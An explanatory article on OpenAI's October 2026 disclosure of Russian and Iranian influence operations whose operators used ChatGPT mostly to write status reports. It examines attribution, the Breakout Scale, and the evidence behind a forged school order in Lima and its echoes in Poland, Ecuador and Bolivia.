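# How operators' ChatGPT-written status reports exposed Russian and Iranian influence operations

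## What OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it had banned two groups of accounts whose users worked on such operations, one in Russia and one in Iran. The Russian group had mostly used ChatGPT for office work, including writing reports to their bosses about their activities. From these reports, OpenAI learned what the group had been doing outside ChatGPT, which the company could not have observed itself.

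Those write-ups are internal status reports, in which operators (the people who do an operation's daily work) tell a superior or client what they did and achieved. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, compared the operators to other people who use chatbots to get through routine work. He said the Russians wanted a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught."

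### The two operations

OpenAI's announcement, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, calls the Russian case Dark Clark. Johnson explained in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) that the name comes from Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI does not offer its models there, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Most of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some targeted domestic politics in the region, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. They also used it to produce some fake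 material, which NPR described as a minority of the workload.

OpenAI named the Iranian case Bogus Bylines. The operators wrote mainly in Persian, also used VPNs, and focused on the US-Iran war that began earlier in 2026. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles under those names and to draft emails pitching the articles to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments and, like the Russians, some internal reports. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm.

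OpenAI banned both sets of accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it also said it had shared information on both cases with "the relevant authorities", a phrase that doesn't specify which authorities or countries. A ban ends access to one tool, and operators can come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation whose operators tried the company's models again after it had exposed them a year earlier.

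Some of the coverage was misleading about what AI had contributed. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an AFP story published in The Straits Times, presented the case as another example of states using AI to spread propaganda "on a mass scale". That description fits the Russian operation badly. According to OpenAI, the Social Research Center's local staff, who seem not to have known whom they worked for, produced most of its original content themselves. OpenAI compared the operation to the complex influence operations of the years before AI, with some workflows made easier.

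### The terms

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as an influence attempt in which the people behind it hide their identity or intentions. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses a slightly looser definition, which includes any effort to influence public debate or political decisions that relies even partly on covert activity. Neither definition requires the content to be false, so an accurate article about the war can qualify if it has a fake byline. An embassy's false statement does not qualify if the embassy issues it openly in its own name.

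The Iranian operation used seven personas, invented people through whom its operators acted. One was Ervin B. Hoskins, whose biography read "an American freelance writer".

A front organisation looks independent, but the operation secretly controls it. The Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, subjects with no obvious link to Ukraine. Unlike a persona, a front can employ real people who do research in good faith.

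A placement is a story or article that an operation gets published by an outlet it does not own, so a post on Hoskins's own X account does not count, however many people read it. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 such articles by four of the fake Iranian authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR.

Attribution is a judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about which country, organisation or person ran an operation. It usually rests on several weak clues that support the same conclusion. For example, in a handbook for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Jacob Wallis describes how a team at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute studied 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state in 2019. The accounts claimed to belong to people all over the world, but they posted during Beijing working hours. Twitter had also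 found that some of them connected from mainland Chinese addresses with unblocked access to the site, which the Chinese government blocks. The posting hours alone would prove little, since many people live in that time zone, but together with the unblocked access they support a judgement that the state was involved.

In October 2026 OpenAI attributed the accounts to countries more firmly than to organisations. It said the accounts originated in Russia and Iran, but it named no Russian government body or intelligence agency, and said only that the evidence suggested connections to Politology, a Russian influence organisation. This caution is reasonable because, as Jackson and colleagues warn, blaming the wrong state could lead governments to impose sanctions on it or retaliate against it.

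### What an AI company can and cannot see

A company like OpenAI has an unusual view of an influence operation because it can see the prompts, including any pasted text, and the outputs. It also has account signals, such as the language of the prompts, where a connection appears to come from and similarities in how several accounts behave. OpenAI's investigators put more weight on the pattern than on any single exchange, according to the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That makes sense because most of the individual requests are ordinary. A request to tidy up an article about the Middle East could come from any freelance writer, but it is more suspicious when it comes from accounts that also invented the freelance writer.

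OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social media platforms, and for help extracting usernames from text and formatting data for worksheets. Together, these requests show how the operators organised their work, though none of them was for propaganda. The same accounts also asked for help with work reports, so the Russian operators in the October disclosure were not the first to make this mistake.

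Most of what an operation does, though, happens outside ChatGPT. OpenAI cannot see who ran a fake account on X, what an editor thought of a pitch, or what was said at a meeting in La Paz. It also cannot see what operators do with other companies' AI tools, which the people behind Stop News used to make videos for YouTube. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that AI is "only one part of the overall ecosystem".

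Investigators can narrow the gap by looking in public for what they find in the accounts. In the June 2026 case, they matched an AI-edited picture of a data centre to a post on X. In the Iranian case, they looked up the Hoskins persona's social media profiles. The Straits Times reported from OpenAI's screenshots that X's transparency information showed the supposed American had connected through a "West Asia android app", and that Instagram's placed the account in Iran. This information strengthens the evidence because it comes from two companies with no access to the ChatGPT accounts.

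In an ordinary propaganda case, an AI company sees the content being made and has to search for where it was distributed. In most of the Dark Clark cases, however, OpenAI saw descriptions of campaigns carried out by other means, rather than operators making campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny. The descriptions included details that OpenAI could not have found by searching X. Johnson notes that the operators discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire at the Social Research Center, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably ran it.

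A description of an event is much weaker evidence than a record of one. OpenAI can be confident that an operator typed a claim into ChatGPT, but the chat does not show that the claim was true or that the finished report ever reached the operator's superior. Operators also have a reason to exaggerate, since people write status reports partly to keep their jobs. OpenAI said that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

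### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to rate how far each operation got. Ben Nimmo published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before joining OpenAI as an investigator. Outside researchers rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, so they cannot easily say whether it succeeded. *The Breakout Scale* proposes that they look instead at where the content travelled, which anyone can observe and check as soon as it appears. The table below gives an example for each of the scale's six categories. The examples for categories one, three and six are invented, and the others are OpenAI's ratings from October 2026.

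| Category | Nimmo's criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | A dozen fake accounts praise a mayor in a single Facebook group, and only its members notice |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform | The Iranian operators' social media comments |
| Three | It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities | A faked audio clip moves from TikTok to X and Telegram, and unconnected groups share it, but no news outlet picks it up |
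| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it | The Iranian operators' articles |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it | Dark Clark |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | A ministry suspends a visa programme because of a forged letter |

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Johnson writes that few operations have done so since. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and Dark Clark was the first to be rated five.

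OpenAI's use of the categories differs a little from Nimmo's wording. His fifth category requires a prominent person to amplify the operation, but NPR reported that OpenAI gave Dark Clark a five because a campaign had led to a public response from a political figure. The Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one such event then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. Responding to a story is different from amplifying it, though a politician's angry response usually amplifies it too.

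Nimmo's summary of the fourth category refers to "mainstream media", but OpenAI described the outlets that ran the Iranian articles as small to medium. OpenAI also rated the articles a four and the Iranian comments a two, though some headlines gave the whole operation a four.

Dark Clark could arguably even belong in the sixth category. Nimmo's criterion for a six is concrete action, and a school that holds an event because of a forged email meets it. But this depends on whether the email really was the reason, and the scale has no step for checking that.

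A category on the Breakout Scale does not measure harm or persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) describes the scale as a way to estimate impact "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted". The scale also suits operations meant to go viral better than it suits others.

### Three questions to keep apart

The Peruvian story involves separate claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the event happened, and there is evidence for this outside the operators' own reports, because the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that a school did hold such an activity.

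It is harder to establish whether the operators caused the event. They claimed to have sent the schools instructions in May 2026 from a fake email address in the name of Lima's regional education directorate. A press report that the event took place is consistent with that claim, but it is equally consistent with a teacher having the idea and the operators reading about it in the paper. The email itself, or a head teacher who remembers receiving it, would largely settle the matter. Without such evidence, the operators may be taking false credit, which means claiming to have caused an event that the operation did not cause. False credit is hard to detect because the event is often real.

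It is unclear whether any of this changed anyone's mind. The Polish politician's response shows that the story reached the politician, a far-right member of the European Parliament, but not that it changed the politician's view of Bandera's admirers. Nor is it evidence of what Peruvian parents or Polish newspaper readers came to believe. Measuring that would require comparing people who saw a story with similar people who did not, which researchers have struggled to do even for far larger cases. *Assessing FIMI Impact* (2026), a SAUFEX Consortium training module on foreign information manipulation, lists Russian interference in the 2016 American election and the Brexit vote among the cases where a confident answer is exceptionally difficult.

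## What the Russian operators told their superiors

OpenAI found that the Russian operators used ChatGPT more for paperwork than for propaganda. NPR and Bot Mutiny both report this without a figure, so paperwork could account for 55% of the chats or 95%. The operators' ChatGPT use also may not reflect how they spent their time. Drafting a two-page report can take dozens of messages, while registering a fake email address takes none, so a group that spent most of its week on campaigns could still use ChatGPT only to write memos.

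### The reports as documents

The operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Russian, so the finished reports were probably in Russian too. But *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), a post in the newsletter Unmasking Russia, reports that they also had ChatGPT translate and edit materials. They had campaigns and staff in Latin America, so they probably had a lot to translate.

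The unidentified superior might have been a manager in the same office, a head office or a paying client. This affects how far to believe the reports, because a manager who saw the operators every day would be hard to deceive about whether they had hired a researcher, while a client in another city might accept almost any claim that came with a press cutting.

The operators reported on campaign stunts, such as the forged instructions to schools in Peru, and on running the Social Research Center. The duller passages about running the center revealed more than those about the stunts.

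### The Social Research Center

According to NPR, the operators wrote that they ran a fake think tank in Latin America and had recruited researchers to interview experts and write reports. Lautman adds that they used the name Mia Clark to hire the researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. To a researcher, this would have looked like an ordinary remote job, since many people never meet their boss in person. A manager abroad might assign a report on Indian traders in Panama, and the researcher would interview a historian and write it.

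Lautman reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the centre had published, many of them original research. The articles were public, so this evidence does not depend on the operators' honesty. They show that the centre was a real research organisation with staff, but not who was in charge of it. If the articles kept to the centre's stated Indian themes, someone could have read them all looking for Russian propaganda and found none.

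It is not clear why the operators wanted a fake think tank. They may have been building a reputation to use later. OpenAI's August 2026 report on another fake institute similarly described assets that the operators could scale up over time. A think tank also provides an excuse to contact people. An academic or a former minister who would ignore a message from a stranger in Russia might well accept an interview with a research platform. Or the centre may have given the operators something respectable to put in their reports, since they could show a superior sixty articles whether or not anybody read them.

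The claim that the researchers were unwitting should also be treated with care. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the staff "conducted research tasks in good faith", but OpenAI prefaced this with "the available evidence suggests". Much of that evidence presumably comes from the operators' own chats, and operators have a reason to assure a superior that their cover is intact. The best argument that the staff didn't know is that inventing the Mia Clark persona to give them instructions makes little sense if they already knew who was behind her. An individual researcher may still have wondered where the money came from, but only the researchers could say whether any of them did.

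### Did the operators run the centre?

Johnson reported that OpenAI inferred from the discussions of wages, hiring and firing that the group probably controlled the centre, rather than working for it or observing it.

The inference relies on pay and staffing being a manager's decisions. A researcher knows their own salary and may complain about a colleague's, but rarely has reason to discuss the whole pay scale with a superior. The Clark persona strengthens the inference, because whoever wrote the messages sent under Clark's name was in effect the head of the centre. The obvious candidate is a group in Russia that was also discussing the staff's wages.

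The operators were almost certainly somebody's employees or contractors, since they reported to a superior. But their position was very different from that of the staff in Latin America, who apparently thought they worked for Clark. The operators controlled the centre in the sense that they ran it from day to day. The staffing discussions don't show who paid for it or who could have closed it down.

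The wage scales suggest that the operators were more than observers of the think tank. The group took credit for events it had nothing to do with, so it could have done the same with a think tank. But someone trying to impress a superior this way would talk about the think tank's articles and distinguished interviewees, and would have no reason to mention what a junior researcher earns. The lie would also be risky, since the superior might ask to see the budget.

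The reports may also have come from a coordinator, which is harder to rule out. One team could have run the centre and another the campaigns, while someone else collected everyone's updates and used ChatGPT to turn them into a report for the boss. That person's chats would contain wages, dismissals and forged emails, even though they managed none of it. This would explain why the accounts contained so much reporting and so little propaganda. It doesn't explain every account, because some operators did make fake material with ChatGPT. But OpenAI banned a group of accounts, and their users may have had different jobs.

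If there was a coordinator, the main finding that the centre belonged to the same Russian organisation would still hold, but the claim that the banned users themselves were in charge would have to change. OpenAI allows for this by calling control likely, whereas Lautman states as fact that the operators hired and paid the researchers. OpenAI's more cautious version fits the evidence better. A chat in which an operator drafted Clark's instructions to a researcher, or a record of who sent the salaries, would nearly settle who was in charge.

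### Two earlier fronts

OpenAI called the centre "the most complex attempt to run a front identity that we've disrupted", in a passage that Johnson quotes. Six weeks earlier, on 25 August 2026, OpenAI had reported banning ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, whose users promoted a different front, the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI said then that it had never before disrupted a Russia-linked operation that went to such lengths.

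The Burke Institute filled its website with stolen articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles published between September 2025 and May 2026 that the site linked to its supposed experts, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were years old, and others carried the wrong author's name. The site credited an article about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor to a professor at the University of Nottingham, though Yunas Samad of Bradford University had written it and Cambridge University Press had published it.

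The Burke Institute misattributed an article on migration that it copied from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank. The original had three authors, one of them named Kate Hooper. The copy appeared under the name of Kate Howell, whom the site presented as a Migration Policy Institute expert, with a photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry who has that name. Someone may have searched for the wrong name. OpenAI interpreted the copying as a way to make the site look legitimate while hiding where its content came from.

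The institute published cruder material alongside the borrowed scholarship. It had invented a "sovereignty index", which OpenAI said cast Russia in a favourable light, and it issued reports on countries and their scores. One said that under Emmanuel Macron "France was opened like a safe with historical capital". Another gave the United States the highest score in the world but accused Donald Trump of giving away some of the country's autonomy in Beijing. None of these reports came from OpenAI's models. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, and told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian.

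They were less careful on the website itself. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the party alliance Germans call the traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. As OpenAI points out, an English or German speaker would be unlikely to use that word, so the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic original.

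The institute's list of experts was another weakness because it included famous people, such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, who could be asked whether they had joined. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that the list also contained at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

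The Social Research Center avoided most of these problems by using real local researchers. They wrote new articles, so a search engine would not find earlier copies, and they were unlikely to leave Russian words in the text. If a suspicious reader emailed one of them, a real person would reply and sincerely deny working for Russia. But real staff need wages and supervision, and somebody has to account for both. The Burke Institute listed professors on its website without their knowledge, so its operators had no need to discuss their salaries. Discussions of staff wages and supervision at the Social Research Center persuaded OpenAI that the operators controlled it.

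Influence operations used respectable-looking fronts before either case. NPR reported that OpenAI compared the centre to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet. That operation had links to the Internet Research Agency, which was owned by the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin and took part in Russia's efforts to influence the 2016 American election. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, so the comparison supports OpenAI's view that AI made this sort of work easier but was not necessary for it. The comparison is weak evidence that the same people ran both operations, because anyone could have read about the 2020 operation in the news and copied it.

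The two think tanks also differed in how much attention they attracted. OpenAI put the Burke Institute operation at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale. Its posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. Dark Clark's category five rating came from the school events in Peru, so it does not show how well the Social Research Center did.

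### Forged documents and audio scripts

Producing propaganda material was the smaller part of the Russian operators' work with ChatGPT. Antoniuk reported that they used it to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and that some of this material circulated online. The operation's fake recordings included clips aimed at audiences in Ecuador and Bolivia.

Language models are well suited to writing fake leaks. A leaked memo has to sound like an official wrote it, which a foreigner would find difficult in Spanish, and an audio script has to sound like somebody talking carelessly in private. Antoniuk's account mentions ChatGPT only in connection with the words, however. Someone still had to supply a voice for the recording and get it in front of people.

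Chats in which operators used ChatGPT to make forgeries were a minority, but each one can give OpenAI better evidence than a status report that only describes a forgery. Suppose an operator asks for a script on Monday, and a recording with the same sentences appears on Telegram on Wednesday. The operator had the words before the public did, which is very hard to explain unless the operator's group was involved. If the operator had only written "we released a recording" in a report that Friday, the evidence would be much weaker, since anyone could have heard the recording by then.

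The same test could apply to the reports themselves. If an operator wrote about a planned event before it took place, that would be good evidence of inside knowledge, but a report that mentions an event only after newspapers have covered it deserves more suspicion.

### How far to trust the account records

This evidence is valuable mainly because the operators did not write it for the public. They had no reason to mislead OpenAI and evidently didn't expect it to read their memos. Outside researchers usually work with posts, articles and fake profiles, which the operators designed for strangers to see. An internal discussion of who should be fired is much more likely to reflect how things really were than a website's account of who runs it.

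Although the reports were private, the operators still wanted to impress their superior, and this affects some statements more than others. Their claims about pay at the centre were probably accurate, because getting them wrong would not have helped the operators and the superior could presumably have checked. Their claims about the centre's influence are more doubtful, because they made the operators look successful and hardly anyone could have disproved them.

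Outsiders also have to take a good deal on trust, because they have only OpenAI's summary of the texts and the passages it chose to quote. They cannot tell how typical those passages are, or how often the operators admitted to failures. OpenAI has some interest in its discoveries being important, although it also has reason to dislike announcing that Russians had been using its product. The Burke Institute case is easier to check, because anyone can compare the article the institute is said to have copied with the original, whereas only OpenAI has seen the full memos.

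OpenAI also had limited insight into what happened outside ChatGPT. In the Burke Institute case, a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it, but OpenAI said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In Fish Food, a campaign by accounts linked to the pro-Kremlin outlet Rybar, the operators generated batches of posts in several languages that later appeared on Telegram and X. OpenAI could not independently confirm how the posts got there, according to The Record, the news site Antoniuk writes for.

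The gap is probably wider for Dark Clark, because the status reports don't include the superiors' replies. A superior might have congratulated the operators or demanded to know why the figures looked wrong, but the reply would have come by email or in a meeting, and OpenAI would have seen it only if an operator pasted it into a chat. The operators may also have done some tasks without ChatGPT's help, so a task's absence from the chats doesn't show that they failed to do it.

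When ChatGPT turns rough notes into a polished report, it may add claims that the notes do not support. For example, if an operator pasted in a list of the week's news from Buenos Aires and asked for a formal report, the model might put the list under the heading "Results", presenting a protest the operator had only read about as an achievement. An operator in a hurry might not notice the change, or might welcome it. OpenAI blamed the operators for the false credit in these reports, and it could compare what they typed with what ChatGPT wrote. Their superiors saw only the finished reports. Who introduced an exaggeration matters for judging the operators' honesty, but the claim needs the same checking either way.

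Despite these weaknesses, Linvill was right that using ChatGPT to write reports helped get the operators caught, since OpenAI would have known far less if they had written their own memos. OpenAI had drawn a similar lesson from the Burke Institute, where an investigation that began with some social media posts uncovered a fake institution. In both cases, the operators used ChatGPT for a minor part of the job and revealed much of the rest. Other operators could avoid leaving such evidence for an AI company to find by writing their reports without help or drafting them with a model that runs on the office's own computer.

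## Checking the Russian claims against press reports and official denials

To check a claim in a status report, a researcher looks for a source that the operators did not write, such as a newspaper article, a fact-check or a government statement. The source may show that the event happened or, less often, that the operators caused it. Sometimes it shows only that somebody wrote about the event, perhaps repeating what the operators had told them.

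Searching press coverage is a good way to identify events an operator invented, but a poor way to tell whether the group caused a real event. Suppose an operator's report lists ten events, six that the group caused and four that the operator found in the news. A researcher will find coverage of all four, but some of the other six may have gone unreported. The search could therefore make the false claims look better supported than the true ones.

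A trace is more useful if it contains details that someone following the news could not have known. The education authority that the operators claimed to have impersonated in the Peru hoax published such a trace.

### The forged order in Peru

The operators wrote that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima while posing as the regional education authority. On 20 July 2026, UGEL 06, one of the city's seven local education offices, issued a circular, *Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR* (2026), warning its schools about a forged order. Attached were a copy of the forgery and a 17 July memo from the regional director of education, whose name the forger had used. Neither the circular nor the memo mentions Russia. Both predate OpenAI's announcement by more than eleven weeks, so the officials were not repeating OpenAI's findings.

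The forged order, dated 12 May, required every public school in the capital to hold a 10-to-15-minute activity on 21 May for a national day of cultural and linguistic diversity. It also required teachers to display portraits of President Volodymyr Zelensky, Stepan Bandera and Symon Petliura and present them as heroes of modern Ukraine. Petliura led a short-lived Ukrainian state after the First World War, and his troops murdered Jews in pogroms.

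Bandera led the more radical wing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists. Some Ukrainians admire him for fighting for independence before and during the Second World War. The Germans imprisoned him for much of the war, but his followers formed the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), which killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians in Volhynia and neighbouring regions. His photograph on a classroom wall could cause real anger in Poland, though few pupils in Lima would have recognised him.

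The date given for the diversity day, 21 May, is the United Nations' World Day for Cultural Diversity, so a head teacher could easily have found the order plausible. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, nevertheless describes the diversity day as fictitious.

The forger told each school to send at least seven photographs, a video and a report on its own letterhead giving the approximate number of pupils and the name of the person in charge. Schools had until nine o'clock that evening to send everything to a Gmail account whose name included the authority's web address. The forger promised the three best schools a grant of US$15,000. The Spanish text uses the English word "grant", which Russian has also borrowed. This is weak evidence of a Russian author, since many Spanish speakers who deal with foreign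 donors also use the word.

The forger asked head teachers for seven photographs of a ten-minute activity. An education authority has little need for so many, but influence operators could use them in newspapers and in a status report to a superior.

The regional authority gave several reasons for calling the order false. Its file number belonged to a private citizen's unrelated request for an electronic mailbox. Ukraine's embassy said it had not coordinated the activity or sent any documents about it. The authority also pointed to the demand for photographs, the unofficial email address and the unexplained money. The file number is the best of these reasons because officials could look it up in their own records, while the embassy would probably have denied involvement in any case.

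The circular is good evidence that someone forged the order and that it circulated. It does not identify the forger or give the number of schools that received or obeyed the order. The authority was still asking its local offices for evidence of where the order came from.

### The school in San Borja

NPR cited the report in Extra as evidence that one school had held the activity. Another Peruvian newspaper article, La Razón's *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026), identified the school as Romeo Luna Victoria, in Lima's San Borja district. It reported that teachers there displayed portraits of Bandera, Petliura and Zelensky.

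Those are the three men named in the forged order. A teacher who wanted to celebrate Ukraine might well have thought of Zelensky, but would be unlikely to add the other two without a list. The match makes it very likely that the school was following the order rather than a teacher's own idea.

On other points, the article is weak evidence. It came out on 26 June, five weeks after the day named in the order, and gives no date for the activity. Much of it comes from posts by two X users. La Razón described one of them as a Ukrainian citizen who had heard about the activity from a friend at the school. The article quotes no head teacher, pupil or diplomat. It is unclear from the article whether the X users were sincere or the operators ran the accounts to supply newspapers with quotations.

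The photograph's file name suggests that someone sent it over WhatsApp on 25 June, the day before publication. An image of La Razón's own front page has the same kind of file name, so the newsroom probably shares pictures over WhatsApp, and the photograph's file name is only weak evidence of a tip from the operators.

La Razón also reported that the embassy had supported the activity, which the forged order implied and the embassy later denied. The article is therefore probably right about the portraits but probably wrong about who was behind them. A researcher who used it only to confirm the event would miss that it had repeated the hoax's central lie.

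The article also says the embassy supplied materials disputing that Ukrainian insurgents were responsible for the massacre in Volhynia. This claim does not appear in the forged order, which asked teachers only to show the portraits and explain the men's contribution to Ukrainian culture. The schools may have received other material, or someone may have added Volhynia to the story later. Either way, it was the detail most likely to interest a Polish newspaper.

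### From Peru to Poland

Myśl Polska, a small nationalist publication sympathetic to Russia, published the Polish story on 2 July. NPR calls it a news report, but its headline, roughly "Zelensky as Bandera's successor", reads more like that of an opinion piece. The headline also includes the surname Piskorski, almost certainly that of Mateusz Piskorski, a former member of the Polish parliament who founded the pro-Russian party Zmiana.

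According to Lautman, the operators claimed to have got the stories published in both countries, and OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared. The operators may have sent the story to Myśl Polska, but a writer who already held these views could have found the Peruvian coverage without their help and written the same article. Myśl Polska counts as an outlet the operation did not own, but the story did not have to get past a sceptical editor there, so its publication is weak evidence that it could have persuaded a mainstream Polish newspaper.

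The accounts of the politician's response differ slightly. NPR reported that the Polish article prompted the member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for Bandera's admirers. Bot Mutiny reported that some of the press stories included the politician's reaction. If the original story included the reaction, its writer may simply have asked for a comment. That would be weaker evidence of spread than if the politician had read the article and decided to act on it.

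The politician may not have needed much prompting either. Zelensky had recently named a military unit after the "Heroes of UPA", and Rzeczpospolita's *„Teraz kult Bandery jest”. Ukraiński politolog o Ukrainie* (2026) described the reaction in Poland as an earthquake. In that interview, published on 3 June, the Kyiv political scientist Volodymyr Fesenko said the war had spread a cult of Bandera beyond western Ukraine, but that nobody in Kyiv had meant to offend Poles. Poland's president then stripped Zelensky of the country's highest honour. Kyiv Independent's *Fact check* called the row the most serious crisis between the two countries in years.

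Polish politicians were therefore routinely attacking Bandera's admirers that week without any involvement from Peru. The day after the Myśl Polska story, for example, *Stosunki z Ukrainą. Bosak* (Bugaj, 2026) quoted the nationalist politician Krzysztof Bosak calling the Bandera tradition inherently anti-Polish.

Other Russian efforts also pushed this theme. The Kyiv Independent reported that a bot network called Matryoshka posted fakes about the dispute on 22 June. On 5 July, Russia's security service, the FSB, published material about a UPA commander that included an unverified quotation about killing Poles. *Take away Western weapons and keep the Banderites out of the EU* (Zadyraka, Pylypenko and Prysiazhniuk, 2026) describes how pro-Russian Telegram channels immediately spread the quotation. It analyses 384 posts from the first six days of July, just before Poland's annual day of remembrance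 for the Volhynia victims. Anyone behind these efforts could have told a superior that they had stirred up Polish politicians.

OpenAI says, in a passage NPR quotes, that the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions". Plenty of evidence shows that it fed on those tensions, but the only evidence that it fed into them is a remark by one politician, who might have said much the same anyway.

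| Link in the Peruvian case | Evidence outside the operators' reports | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forged an order from Lima's education authority | The copy and the warning that UGEL 06 sent to schools | Confirmed |
| The operators sent it | None in public | Rests on the operators' word and OpenAI's judgement |
| A school held the activity | Articles in Extra and La Razón | Confirmed for one school |
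| The school was following the forged order | The same three portraits | Very likely |
| Several schools took part and sent photographs | None in public | Rests on the operators' word |
| Peruvian and Polish outlets published stories | The articles themselves | Confirmed |
| The operators arranged the stories | None in public | Rests on the operators' word |
| A Polish member of the European Parliament responded | OpenAI's and NPR's accounts | Confirmed |
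| The politician would otherwise have stayed silent | None, and the row was already under way | Doubtful |

The claim in the second row would be much better supported if an operator's messages mentioned the three portraits or the Gmail address in May, before the newspapers covered the activity, but press accounts of the case do not give the dates of the messages. OpenAI warned readers not to trust the operators' claims but still called the stunt "the Russian fake", so it presumably had some reason to believe this one.

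### Ecuador and Bolivia

The campaigns in Ecuador included a similar school hoax. According to BlackSeaNews, forged directives led some schools to organise a ceremonial pledge of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the American founder of the private military company Blackwater. Regional media covered the scandal and the education minister condemned it. BlackSeaNews relied on another Ukrainian site, which had relied on a third, so its details should be treated with more caution than NPR's. But the method closely resembles the one in Peru, and a pledge to a foreign military contractor would embarrass Noboa as Bandera's portrait embarrassed Ukraine.

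Johnson links to a June 2026 post on X by the Ecuadorian minister Gilda Alcívar as an example of the denials OpenAI cited, but does not say what Alcívar was denying. It may have been the school pledge, since BlackSeaNews mentions a minister's response to that hoax, but the post can't be counted as confirmation of every Ecuadorian story.

Another campaign concerned the war in Ukraine. In March 2026 the Ecuadorian fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight against Russia, and found the claim false. Its article confirms that the video existed by March, but Johnson does not explain how OpenAI connected it to the operators.

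The operators also spread fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians, according to Johnson. The evidence may be stronger in this case, because the group used ChatGPT to write audio scripts. If the script for the consul's insults was among them, OpenAI has something close to a first draft of the fake audio. Neither Antoniuk nor Johnson explicitly makes that connection.

In Bolivia, the fake recording came out during anti-government protests in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government officially denied the claim on Facebook. Johnson attributes the recording to the Russian group, but the denial confirms only that the rumour had reached officials.

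The Ecuadorian and Bolivian fakes could have caused trouble even if few people believed them. If a few thousand residents of La Paz had filled their bathtubs, the city could have had a real water problem. But press accounts don't report a rush to store water, and an official denial of the fake isn't evidence that one happened.

### The operators' false credit

Lautman distinguishes the false credit that OpenAI found in the reports from the exaggeration they also contained. An operator who plants one article and reports a national scandal is exaggerating, but a researcher can still find the planted article. When an operator takes false credit for an event, the group had no connection to it.

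Most of the coverage gave no examples. BlackSeaNews gave two stories that the operators claimed responsibility for, one about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine and the other a rumour that Bolivian banks would restrict cash withdrawals. The article doesn't make clear whether the operators really spread these stories or someone else invented them. The operators also claimed credit for some Argentine stunts that others had already linked to Politology. That claim may be false, or it may be a clue about whom they worked for.

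BlackSeaNews also reported that the operators asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own. If that is accurate, it is the most damaging example, because the operators must have known they had not caused those incidents. An operator who spreads a rumour about cash withdrawals, by contrast, might sincerely believe that it caused a queue at a bank.

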